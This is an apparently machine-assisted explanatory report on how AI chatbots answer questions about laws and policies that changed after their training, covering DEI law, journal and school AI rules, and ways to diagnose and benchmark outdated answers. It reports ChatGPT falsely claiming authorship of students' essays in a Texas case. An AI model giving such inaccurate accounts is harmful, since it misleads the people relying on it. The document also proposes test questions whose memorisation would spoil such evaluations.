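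In a separate Illinois case, a nonprofit for women in the skilled trades won an injunction against part of Order 14173 on First Amendment grounds, and a judge later refused to narrow it, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Courts have therefore ruled both for and against the DEI orders, and an answer that mentions only one of these outcomes is inadequate.

### Private employers

Those contract terms do not apply to employers without federal contracts. The Harvard ruling does not directly bind these employers either, and it did not interpret Title VII. A chatbot that tells a shop owner that the Supreme Court banned diversity hiring in 2023 is misapplying a ruling on university admissions.

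The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, published two documents on DEI in March 2025. According to Ogletree Deakins, they indicate that an employer may be discriminating even if race or sex was only one factor in a decision. They also suggest opening training and mentoring programs to everyone, and warn that employee groups closed to some staff may be unlawful. The shorter one, the EEOC's *What to Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2025), adds that the law may protect an employee who objects to a DEI training if the employee gives specific facts to support the belief that it violates Title VII.

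These documents had a lower status than formal guidance, though news reports often called them new guidance. Mondaq's *EEOC and Department of Justice Issue Technical Assistance on DEI* explains that formal guidance needs a majority vote of the commission, which then had only two members and no quorum. The agency's head could issue "technical assistance" alone because it only applies existing policy.

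In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that plaintiffs from majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of evidence in job discrimination cases. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, claimed that she had lost a promotion and then her job to gay colleagues. Some appeals courts had required plaintiffs like her to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Court did not decide whether Ames had suffered discrimination or whether DEI programs are lawful. A model's answer is therefore outdated if it still lists the extra evidence as a requirement, and describing *Ames* as a ruling against DEI overstates the decision.

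The EEOC had a quorum again by June 29, 2026, when it voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action and a related chapter of its compliance manual. EEOC (2026) argues that the guidelines contradicted both Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions. Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, points out that the agency relied on *Ames*, among other decisions. The rescission took effect on July 6. From that date, employers can no longer defend themselves against a discrimination claim by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

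The rescission did not change the Supreme Court's precedents. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) still stand. In *Weber*, the Court allowed a company and a union to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. The present Court might well decide such a case differently, but it has not done so. A model that described *Weber* as overruled would be making the opposite mistake from one that treated *Casey* as current law. But a model that recommended a *Weber*-style plan without mentioning the rescission would expose the employer to legal risk.

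Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw guidelines on disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a seemingly neutral hiring test can be unlawful if it screens out one group without a good business reason. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, so withdrawing the guidelines would remove the agency's advice but leave the statute in place.

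### What the newest models could have learned

GPT-6 Astra's training data ends in April 2026, so it can include *Ames*, the Fourth Circuit's opinion and about five weeks of writing about the March order on contractors, but not the EEOC's vote. Claude Fable 5.2's data ends in the month of the vote and is unlikely to include much about it. Without search, both models' answers will probably describe the 1979 guidelines as offering employers some protection, although that protection ended in July. Neither model's data can include the Mississippi decision in October or the Supreme Court's order in November.

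Searching should fix much of this, but the headlines are easy to misread. *DOJ decision calls EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional* (Appel, 2026) covers an opinion from the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. A model that took "decision" to mean a court ruling would give the opinion far too much authority. Similarly, "Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal" describes a refusal to hear a case, but a model could mistake it for a judgment that the funding cuts were illegal.

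The model also has to work out which rules apply to the user. Many people who ask about a company's mentoring program won't mention whether the company has federal contracts. Asking them would help more than another search, although some won't know the answer.

### Outdated law and political leaning

Most of the changes since 2023 have narrowed what universities and employers may do to promote diversity. Even a model with no political leaning will sound more favorable to affirmative action than current law is if its training data lacks these changes, and a critic could mistake the effect of old data for bias.

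Errors in the other direction help to distinguish outdated knowledge from a political leaning. A model trained on text that covered the January 2025 orders but not the later rulings on research grants would overstate the government's power to cut funding. A model that misses changes whichever side they favor is probably out of date, while a leaning is more likely if its errors all favor one side and include law that was settled long before its training cutoff.

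A presidential order does not make opinions about diversity programs out of date. People disagreed in 2019 about whether diverse teams make better decisions and whether these programs are unfair to people they leave out, and they still do. The March 2026 order includes such opinions alongside its rules, calling DEI activities unethical and costly. A model asked what the order requires should describe the contract clause. If it repeats the criticism of DEI as fact, it takes the administration's side, even if its information is current. The EEOC's chair presented the June vote as a matter of equal treatment, while *Scott Condemns Rescission of Affirmative Action Guidance* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, called it part of a campaign to dismantle civil rights. A chatbot can report the vote and its legal effect without adopting either description.

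The claim "DEI is now illegal" has never been true of all such programs, so it is a different kind of mistake from an outdated claim. In the Fourth Circuit case, the plaintiffs suggested that the administration regards every DEI program as unlawful, and the court replied that the certification rule does not go that far. A model could learn the broader claim from recent text, so newer training data might make this error more common.

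The government also denies that some of these rules are new. The U.S. Department of Justice's *EEOC and Justice Department Warn Against Unlawful DEI-Related Discrimination* presents the March 2025 documents as applying long-standing prohibitions, and the EEOC holds that its 1979 guidelines conflicted with the statute. If the EEOC is right, a chatbot that relied on the guidelines in 2024 described the agency's position correctly but the statute wrongly. Supporters of the guidelines would say that it described both correctly. A grader can check the claim about the agency separately from the claim about the law, as with the CDC's position on vaccines and the vaccines themselves.

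## What do models say about rules on AI-generated work that came after their training?

Rules on AI-generated work were written in response to chatbots, so the first chatbots could not have learned them. Within two months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, school districts, journals and conferences had banned or restricted its use. Several have since reversed their rules.

A brief search found no published test of what models say about these rules. The best-documented error concerns a related question. In May 2023, an instructor in Texas asked ChatGPT whether it had written students' essays, and it answered yes.

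### Early bans and their reversal

Journals first had to decide whether a chatbot could be an author, because some researchers had already credited ChatGPT as one. In January 2023, the publisher Springer Nature decided that it could not, and told authors to document any use of a language model. *Guidelines for Use of Large Language Models (including ChatGPT)*, from the Springer Nature journal *Histochemistry and Cell Biology*, explains that authors are accountable for their work and an AI tool can't be. Elsevier allowed chatbots to improve an article's language but not to interpret data or draw conclusions, according to *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies* (Sankaran, 2023).

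*Science* went further and banned all AI-generated text. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the policy, which treated a violation as scientific misconduct. The ban lasted less than ten months. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that from November 16, 2023, authors could include AI-written text if they acknowledged it in the paper and the cover letter and disclosed the full prompt and the tool's version.

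The machine-learning conference ICML also began by banning text from language models in its 2023 call for papers, unless the text was part of an experiment. Authors asked so many questions that the organizers published the *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM*, which limits the ban to text that a model produced entirely. ACL, a computational linguistics association, then wrote its own policy, noting that predictive keyboards and language checkers had relied on text generation for years. By 2026, ICML allowed authors to use generative AI for writing and research.

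A model that learned only the first version of these rules would give authors outdated answers, because *Science* and ICML now accept text that they used to reject. General newspapers also covered the *Science* ban, but its reversal probably got less attention, so a model could give the old rule even if its training data covers both. Answers about the rule against listing AI as an author are less likely to be outdated, because the major publishers still agree on it.

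### One grammar correction, several rules

Publishers and conferences differ on whether authors must declare that a chatbot corrected their grammar. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) compares three machine-learning conferences and finds that authors must declare such editing at ICLR but not at NeurIPS. The MIT Communication Lab (2023, updated November 2026) reports that Elsevier and the *Nature* journals require a declaration, while *Science* and Sage don't. A chatbot that gives one answer for all of them will be wrong for some authors, no matter how recent its training data is.

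Reviewers face stricter rules than authors. ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 has two sets of rules for reviewers. One bans language models at every stage of reviewing, and the other lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that most major computer science conferences have a policy close to one or the other. When a reviewer asks a chatbot what ICML allows, the correct answer depends on which set of rules applies to them.

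Researchers who get a conference's AI rules wrong can have their own papers rejected. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 506 reviewers who had also submitted papers broke the AI rules they had agreed to, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. Nothing indicates that bad advice from a chatbot misled any of these reviewers.

Medical journals have recently added restrictions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, announced an expanded section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE (2026)). Its current text, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct. The JAMA Network updated its rules in August (NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026)). RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications*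 (2026) reports that the journals no longer accept opinion pieces or letters that AI drafted, but that authors may use AI to check grammar without declaring it. The author of this summary used AI to research and organize it.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, but researchers still rarely disclosed AI use. AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with policies as in those without. Because published papers contain few disclosures, a model trained on them could underestimate how often journals require disclosure.

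The rules in American courts are even more local. In 2023, after some filings cited cases that chatbots had invented, individual federal judges began issuing standing orders on AI for the lawyers who appear before them. Two lawyers in the same courthouse can therefore have different duties, so a chatbot would need the judge's name to answer correctly.

### School limits in 2023 and 2026

New York City's school district blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023, shortly after Los Angeles acted, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Both districts later softened their positions. K-12 Dive reports that Los Angeles let students aged 13 or older use approved tools after they completed lessons in digital citizenship.

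Both cities tightened their rules again in September 2026. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), from the New York City Mayor's Office, announces a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI that affects nearly 600,000 children, or two thirds of enrollment. It covers students up to eighth grade, while high school students can still use generative AI for specific purposes, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Hours later, Los Angeles restricted access for all students while it reviews its safeguards.

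Even a chatbot that has found the new rules may struggle to apply them. Klein (2026) notes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that generative AI is now part of design software, translation tools and programs that read text aloud. Google Search shows AI summaries by default, and Los Angeles has told students not to interact with them. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that the districts probably mean chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a math problem for a student, but he expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" beyond that. A student who asks a chatbot whether a translation app is allowed may need to ask a teacher instead.

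### What early ChatGPT could say about AI writing

We found only one recorded answer from early ChatGPT about whether people should use AI to write. In January 2023, after the news site CNET published AI-generated articles with errors, a reporter asked ChatGPT about the practice, and it argued against AI writing such articles (Digital Trends' *ChatGPT agrees*). This single conversation about an ethical question doesn't show what ChatGPT would have told an author about a journal's policy.

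The model could still have given reasonable advice by analogy with rules on plagiarism, ghostwriting and bought essays, which were common in its training data. From these it could have learned that students shouldn't submit work they didn't write. GPT-2 similarly generated arguments for mask rules without knowledge of COVID-19. But old rules on ghostwriting didn't cover whether an author should declare a grammar correction, or where in the paper to do so.

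### The Texas A&M University-Commerce case

In May 2023, Jared Mumm, an animal science instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce, emailed a class of mostly graduating seniors that they would all receive an "X", meaning incomplete, and that some essays had scored zero. He had pasted the essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. According to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), he tested each paper twice, and ChatGPT responded that it had written all of them.

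The Washington Post reported that one student showed Mumm Google Docs timestamps recorded while she wrote. Texas A&M University-Commerce confirmed in a statement that nobody failed or was barred from graduating over the issue. The university cleared several students, one admitted using ChatGPT, and several others chose to write a new assignment. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) adds that Mumm reversed course and apologized, but the source for the apology is a Reddit user.

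Asking twice could not make the test reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot wrote 10% of the essays in a class, and that ChatGPT answers yes 90% of the time whoever the author is. If its two answers are independent, it will claim an essay both times with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

This applies equally to the students' own essays, so a chatbot wrote 10% of the flagged essays, the same share as in the whole class. Pasting in a few essays from before ChatGPT's release would have revealed the problem.

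ChatGPT's answers about whether it had written students' work were unreliable for two reasons. Its training data ended before instructors began asking chatbots this question, so it could not have learned the warnings that asking doesn't work. It also had no record of what it had written for other users, because its parameters were fixed and a new conversation doesn't contain that text. Newer training data can teach a model to reply that it can't tell, but it can't supply the missing record.

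OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* now states that ChatGPT can't reliably determine whether it wrote a text. OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* calls ChatGPT's answers to such questions "random". If ChatGPT did claim to have written every essay in the Texas case, the students fared worse than they would have with coin tosses, which would have cleared about half of the essays each time.

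Purpose-built detectors also make mistakes. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that wrongly labelled human writing as AI-generated 9% of the time, and later withdrew it because of its low accuracy. A detector that OpenAI tried to train attributed Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence to AI, according to the company's page for educators.

### Can newer models recognize their own text?

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all 2,000 texts and answered whether it had written each one.

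The ten models averaged 82% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones, below the 90% that a model would get by always answering no. GPT-5 and three others almost never identified a text as their own, while GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, did so for nearly half of them. The lowest score on the longer texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% that a model would get by identifying every text as its own, as ChatGPT reportedly did in Texas.

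The models did no better when they had to pick the author from a list of all ten. They were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out its own name on the list because "gpt-5 isn't released yet", an error that can occur because a model's training data ends before its release.

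All the texts in this test came from AI models, so it doesn't show how well models can tell a student's essay from their own writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models predict the next word with more certainty when reading their own text than when reading another model's, so the difference is measurable even if their answers don't reflect it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier tests with mixed results, including one in which extra training made models very good at recognizing their own output. Training may therefore correct the inability, but a chatbot's unaided answer is still poor evidence against a student.

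Even recognizing AI text would not show whether someone broke a rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia compare a reviewer who writes a review and has a model correct the English with one who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot but writes every word of the review. Most conferences allow what the first reviewer did and forbid what the second did, but a detector would be more likely to flag the first review.

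The difficulty is greater when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 papers break a conference's rule, and that a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 80 papers that broke the rule and 99 that followed it.

### A simple test of current models

Researchers could test models on rules that have changed on known dates. The four questions below would be a start:

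| Question | Earlier rule | Rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can I include text written by a chatbot in a paper for *Science*? | No (January to November 2023) | Yes, with disclosure |
| Can I send *JAMA* a letter to the editor that a chatbot drafted? | Yes, with disclosure (until August 2026) | No |
| Can a 14-year-old in a Los Angeles public school use a chatbot in class? | Yes, if the district has approved it and the student has completed the lessons (before the 2026–27 school year) | No |
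| Can I list ChatGPT as an author in a Springer Nature journal? | No (since January 2023) | No |

The first rule became looser and the next two became stricter, so a model couldn't do well just by giving cautious or permissive answers. The last rule hasn't changed, so it is a useful check on whether the model has learned about the subject at all. Each question should go to the model ten times in fresh conversations, first without search, then with search, and finally with the current policy in the prompt. Graders would record whether each answer matches the current rule, the earlier one or neither. They would count "check the policy" as incomplete because it is sound advice but doesn't answer the question.

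The training data for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could both cover *Science*'s decision to lift its ban. The rules for *JAMA* and Los Angeles changed after that data ended, so without search both models would probably give the earlier rules.

A fifth question could repeat the Texas case. The tester would paste in a student's essay from 2019 and ask, "Did you write this?" Answering yes would be wrong, and answering no would be correct but might be a guess. The best answer is that the model can't tell from the text alone.

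## How can one tell whether a wrong answer comes from the training cutoff?

In July 2026, ten AI models gave 571 wrong answers to questions about rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as who qualifies for a subsidized medicine. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, could classify 153 of them. Of these, 66% gave an older Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule and 12% gave a rule that doesn't exist. So at least 101 of the 571 answers (18%) were outdated, and the share could be as high as 91% if all 418 unclassified answers were outdated too.

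A model may also answer wrongly because it is too cautious, leans towards one political side, misunderstands a vague question or relies on a bad web page. Testers can often tell these causes apart by changing one part of the test at a time.

Suppose a chatbot says in December 2026 that abortion is legal in North Dakota. This is wrong because the state's ban came back into force on November 21, 2025. The chatbot's training data may end before that date, but the error could also have another cause.

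### Check whether the answer used to be right

The chatbot's answer was right for the 14 months before the ruling, so it may be outdated. But this is weak evidence, because any wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about a reversed rule will match the old rule, and random guessing would produce that answer half the time.

The chatbot's reasons are more informative. If it cites the September 2024 decision that struck down the ban, it is using information from after that date. If it cites *Roe v. Wade*, its answer reflects the law before June 2022. A wrong answer is also unlikely to match an old rule by chance if the rule is specific. One AusClinBench question concerned a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models in the full test got it wrong, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule.

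A training cutoff can't explain an answer that was never right, such as the New Jersey waiting period that ChatGPT described to Encarnación and Metaxa. For questions on Saudi data protection law, the 2026 benchmark *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* counts citations of Article 57, which doesn't exist, separately from citations of Article 32, which is no longer in force. Models could always answer "unsure", so the format didn't force them to invent anything.

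Testing a model on rules that haven't changed shows whether it is weak on the subject in general. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law. GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 cases about long-established rules, but only seven of ten about a 2018 amendment and related newer law. Perplexity got six of those ten right and Meta AI five. The amendment is years older than GPT-5.2, so the training cutoff can't explain that model's errors. The paper suggests that older case law may outweigh the amendment, but notes that its design can't establish the cause. The newer cases may also have been harder.

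### Ask with and without a date

A tester could ask the chatbot whether abortion was legal or banned in North Dakota in June 2023, January 2025 and December 2025. The right answers are banned, legal and banned. If the chatbot gets all three right but still answers "legal" when the question has no date, it has information about the ruling but fails to use it. If it gets only the last one wrong, the ruling is probably missing from its training data.

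A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because how the question words the date also matters. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, asked models who held various positions in the past. GPT-4o was right 72% of the time when the question named a single day and 76% when it gave the whole period.

Telling a model today's date may not help much either. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used the verb tenses that models associate with different years to infer which year they treat as the present. For OLMo 2 7B, whose data end in December 2023, that year was 2024. But Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia method dated the same model's knowledge to September 2018. A model can therefore place the present in roughly the right year while much of its information is older.

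Dates may be less useful for explaining wrong answers about attitudes than wrong answers about facts. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested six models against surveys from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The models could often predict a country's attitudes at one point in time, but they didn't reliably capture how those attitudes changed.

### Compare models with different training dates

If old data caused the North Dakota error, a model with newer data should answer correctly. But commercial models differ in many ways besides the age of their training data, and a later release doesn't guarantee a better score. On AusClinBench, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max scored 65% and the newer Qwen 3.8 Max scored 57%, though the difference is within the margin of error.

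Researchers can avoid this problem by training the same model design on text up to successive dates, as the TimeLMs project did with tweets. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced two series of models, with a version for each year that builds on the previous year's. *SciTBERT* (2026) instead describes 13 models trained from scratch on scientific and technical text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. As in TimeLMs, later versions have learned from more text as well as newer text.

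These models are also too small to stand in for a chatbot. ChronoGPT, from the first of these projects, has 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Larger models exist with much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1913 and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1930.

Nobody seems to have used a series of models with successive yearly cutoffs to test advice about a rule that changed. The closest study is *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), in which 240 people took part in an experiment with a model trained on text from before 1930. It examined participants' views on the common belief that people used to be more moral, rather than the model's advice.

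An easier method is to test one model on events from different years. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models' accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022. Accuracy then fell and refusals rose for events from 2023 to 2025, when most of the models' training data ended. A drop at the cutoff suggests missing data. Guan and colleagues found a gradual decline for medical guidelines, which suggests that newer rules appear less often in the data.

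### Switch search on and off

Search raised the scores of all ten models in Epstein's July test, to between 84% and 95%. It helped even on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign, though Epstein had expected it to lower scores on those. But in the 50-state audit of abortion law, search hardly changed overall accuracy.

If a model's answer improves with search, the model either lacked the current rule or wasn't using it, but the improvement doesn't show which. If search makes no difference, the model may have had the right information all along, or the search may have returned outdated pages. The tester has to read those pages to find out.

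A search about North Dakota could turn up ABC News' *North Dakota judge strikes down the state's abortion ban*, which describes the law before the ban returned. The article quotes the judge as having "relatively no idea" how the state's supreme court would approach the issue, so a careful reader would look for a later ruling. Models often overlook such clues. Zhu and colleagues found that an outdated passage lowered five models' scores by an average of 18%, and a passage too recent for the question lowered them by 48%. With the dates removed from the too-recent passages, GPT-4o drew 40% of its answers from the misleading text, up from 15%.

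### Supply the current rule

AusClinBench asked 28 models each question twice, once alone and once with the text of the rule. In 791 cases, a model got at least one of the two versions wrong. In 684 of these (86%), it was wrong without the rule and right with it. It was wrong both times in 81 cases and wrong only with the rule in 26. Most errors therefore came from failing to recall the current rule rather than failing to apply it. The hepatitis B experiment used the same approach with only five cases.

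Giving a model the current rule and asking again can't show what it had learned instead. All 28 models answered the vaccine question correctly when given the text, including those that had given outdated answers. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight of the 28 gave an antibiotic dose recommended in another country, and 27 answered correctly once they had the Australian guideline.

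Grading also caused some apparent errors. In an earlier release, models seemed to get 168 answers wrong even with the rule, but many of those answers were correct and only worded differently from the answer key, such as "only if clinically necessary" instead of "clinically necessary". Epstein replaced the free-text answers with lists of options, and the number fell to 77. The lists also made the questions easier, so differences in wording may not explain the whole drop.

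For the North Dakota question, three likely explanations should produce different patterns of answers:

| Test | The ruling is missing from the training data | Older text outweighs the ruling | The chatbot relied on an old web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask without search | "legal" | "legal" | "banned", if the model learned of the ruling |
| Ask without search about December 2025 | "legal" | usually "banned" | "banned", if the model learned of the ruling |
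| Ask with search | usually "banned" | usually "banned" | "legal" |
| Supply the ruling | "banned" | "banned" | "banned" |

If the chatbot still answers "legal" after receiving the ruling, it may have misread the ruling. According to the summary in North Dakota Courts' *New Opinion* (2025), "a sufficient majority was not reached" to declare the law unconstitutional. But three of the five justices considered it unconstitutional, so a model could easily mistake the ruling for a victory for the clinic that sued. Giving the chatbot a plainer source, such as PBS's *Abortion banned again in North Dakota*, would help to check this.

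The question may also be too vague. The ban has exceptions, so the answer "legal" is correct for some abortions. Asking about a ten-week pregnancy that poses no danger to the woman's health would remove the ambiguity. Encarnación and Metaxa's yes-or-no questions about a "DC" had a similar problem.

A chatbot that only recommends a lawyer is being cautious, so graders should count such replies separately. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, declined 20% of the AusClinBench questions and was right on 55% of all the questions but 69% of those it answered. To check for political slant, a tester can include states where the law moved in the opposite direction.

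### Why pretending is a poor substitute

Developers eventually retire old models, so a tester might instead tell a current model to pretend that its knowledge ends in 2021. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The models could often ignore a later fact when the question asked about it directly, but they rarely ignored its consequences:

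| What the model had to ignore | Questions | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A later change in a fact | 675 | 82.5% |
| A new word or meaning | 303 | 70.0% |
| The consequences of a later event | 689 | 19.2% |

One question in the last group is when the Tokyo Olympics would take place, for a model whose knowledge supposedly ends in 2018. The right answer is 2020, because COVID-19 delayed the Games to 2021 only after that cutoff. The paper uses this question to explain the test and doesn't report each model's answer. Another question, about a legal right, is whether EU citizens would be able to work freely in Britain in 2021, as seen from 2015. A model that ignored the Brexit vote would answer yes.

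Models that reason at length before answering did better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 70% to 72% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 48% to 53%. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the instructions by having models first restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates. With the best instructions, Llama 3.3 succeeded 59% of the time, GPT-4o 66% and gpt-oss-120b 71%. These figures aren't comparable with the 19.2% because the study used a stricter measure and only questions that every model could answer normally. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success rate from 51% to 25%, perhaps because it recalled later events as it reasoned.

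Even a current model that pretended perfectly to be in 2021 would not show what an older model would have said, because the two learned from different mixes of text. The current model might stress how fragile *Roe* was, for example, because it has learned from years of writing about the decision being overturned. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tentatively concludes that reliably simulating a historical perspective may require pretraining on text from the period. Asking a current model what the law was in 2021 is a different and easier task.

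### When the answer key is out of date

A correct answer can look wrong if the test is old. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five popular tests released between 2017 and 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time and searched the web for the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the answer keys for these questions did not match what they found. One key still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

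Models with newer information lost points as a result. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but got no credit for it on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the test.

The 64% disagreement rate is hard to explain by age alone. It comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. When people checked a sample of the current answers the researchers' system found, about 90% matched the evidence, so some of the disagreements are probably the system's errors.

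AusClinBench had the same problem on a smaller scale. One question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive antibiotics after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had shortened the minimum from ten years to five in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models lost a point for giving the current answer, and eight gained one for giving the old answer. Giving the models the rule couldn't have exposed the mistake, because that text was also from 2017. Epstein corrected the answer key in October 2026.

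The 50-state audit's answer key is also out of date. It marked "banned" as wrong for North Dakota in April 2025, but that answer has been right since a ruling in November. Anyone who reused the key today would penalize models whose answers reflect the ruling.

### Why success on the news doesn't settle the matter

Search-enabled chatbots can be very accurate about recent events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them from February 9 to 22, 2026, on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages.

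| Chatbot | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

The options made the questions easier. When the researchers repeated the test in both formats on one day in April, accuracy was 87% with options and about 70% without. Turning search off lowered accuracy on the American and Canadian questions by 31 to 46 percentage points.

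Only 1.8% of the errors were classified mainly as confusion about dates or outdated information. Suzgun and colleagues think this figure understates the problem, because some date errors fell into other categories. In over 70% of the errors, the chatbot had found either no useful source or one with different details.

Questions about changed norms are harder than the news questions. In 8% of the errors, the chatbot overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs, and this could happen more often when the model has learned an old rule. The news questions also stated the date and clearly called for a search, while someone who asks whether to shake hands at an interview gives no such hint. One article was enough to answer each news question, but a question about the law may require working out which of several rulings is in force.

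The study's test with false details is more relevant to changed norms. The researchers altered a fact in questions about real events, such as who had published a figure. Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%, and GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. These results come from 100 English questions per model, and all four companies have since released newer models. But people who have missed a change are likely to ask questions that contain false details. Someone who hadn't heard about the November 2025 ruling might ask how late in pregnancy North Dakota allows abortion now that a judge has struck down the ban. A chatbot that accepted the premise would describe outdated law, even with search turned on.

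## What harm have outdated answers caused?

In December 2024, Ireland's High Court considered a written argument from defendants who had no lawyer. They claimed that a 2009 act had repealed section 19 of the Conveyancing Act 1881 and so undermined the power to appoint a receiver, but they had missed a later act that reinstated the section in 2013. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that the judge rejected the argument and thought that generative AI or an unqualified adviser had probably written it. If a chatbot did write it, the training cutoff can't explain the error, because the section came back into force nine years before ChatGPT's release.

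An outdated answer harms someone only when a model gives it, a person sees it and relies on it, and that reliance leads to an injury such as a lost case, a delayed treatment or a wasted journey. The Irish defendants relied on their argument by filing it, but this may not have harmed them, since they may have had no better argument.

Most of the evidence on changed norms stops at the first step, because it comes from tests:

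| Field | Example | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | ChatGPT left Paxlovid out of a reply to a patient's message | Wrong answer. Researchers generated the reply for a test. |
| Medical guidelines | GPT-4 mostly followed the old hepatitis B guideline | Wrong answer. The patients were invented. |
| Affirmative action | GPT-4 based a draft court opinion on *Grutter* | Wrong answer. A law professor was experimenting. |
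| State abortion law | ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that abortion was completely unavailable in her state | A person saw it. She then called a legal helpline. |
| Court filings | Lawyers and self-represented people cited repealed laws and overturned cases | Injury, including costs and professional discipline, though other errors contributed. |

Two other cases caused harm, but neither clearly involved an outdated rule. Wrong visa advice from ChatGPT left an Australian author stranded at an airport. In Texas, responses from ChatGPT that it had written students' essays put the students' grades in doubt.

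### How many people ask

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures from January 2026 in KFF's *AI Health Tools Raise Safety Concerns*. Over 5% of messages to the chatbot are about health care. Users also ask it 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance, including how to compare plans and what they cover.

These numbers measure how many people see answers, not how many act on them. Salon offers more direct evidence of action, an estimate that one person in seven has asked an AI tool a health question instead of seeing a general practitioner. Those people had no appointment at which a doctor could give them the current advice. People report less trust in these tools than their use would suggest. In a KFF poll, only 32% of adults said they would trust an AI health tool to give them personalized information from their medical records.

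Even a small share of outdated answers could reach many people. Suppose that one in a thousand of those 40 million people asks about a recommendation that has changed, and that ChatGPT gives the old version 15% of the time, as GPT-5 did in the test by Guan and colleagues. The number of people who get an outdated answer each day would be

40,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.15 = 6,000.

The one in a thousand is invented, and the 15% comes from multiple-choice questions, so the true figure could be very different. It is even harder to estimate how many of the 6,000 would follow the advice, and how many of those would be worse off for it.

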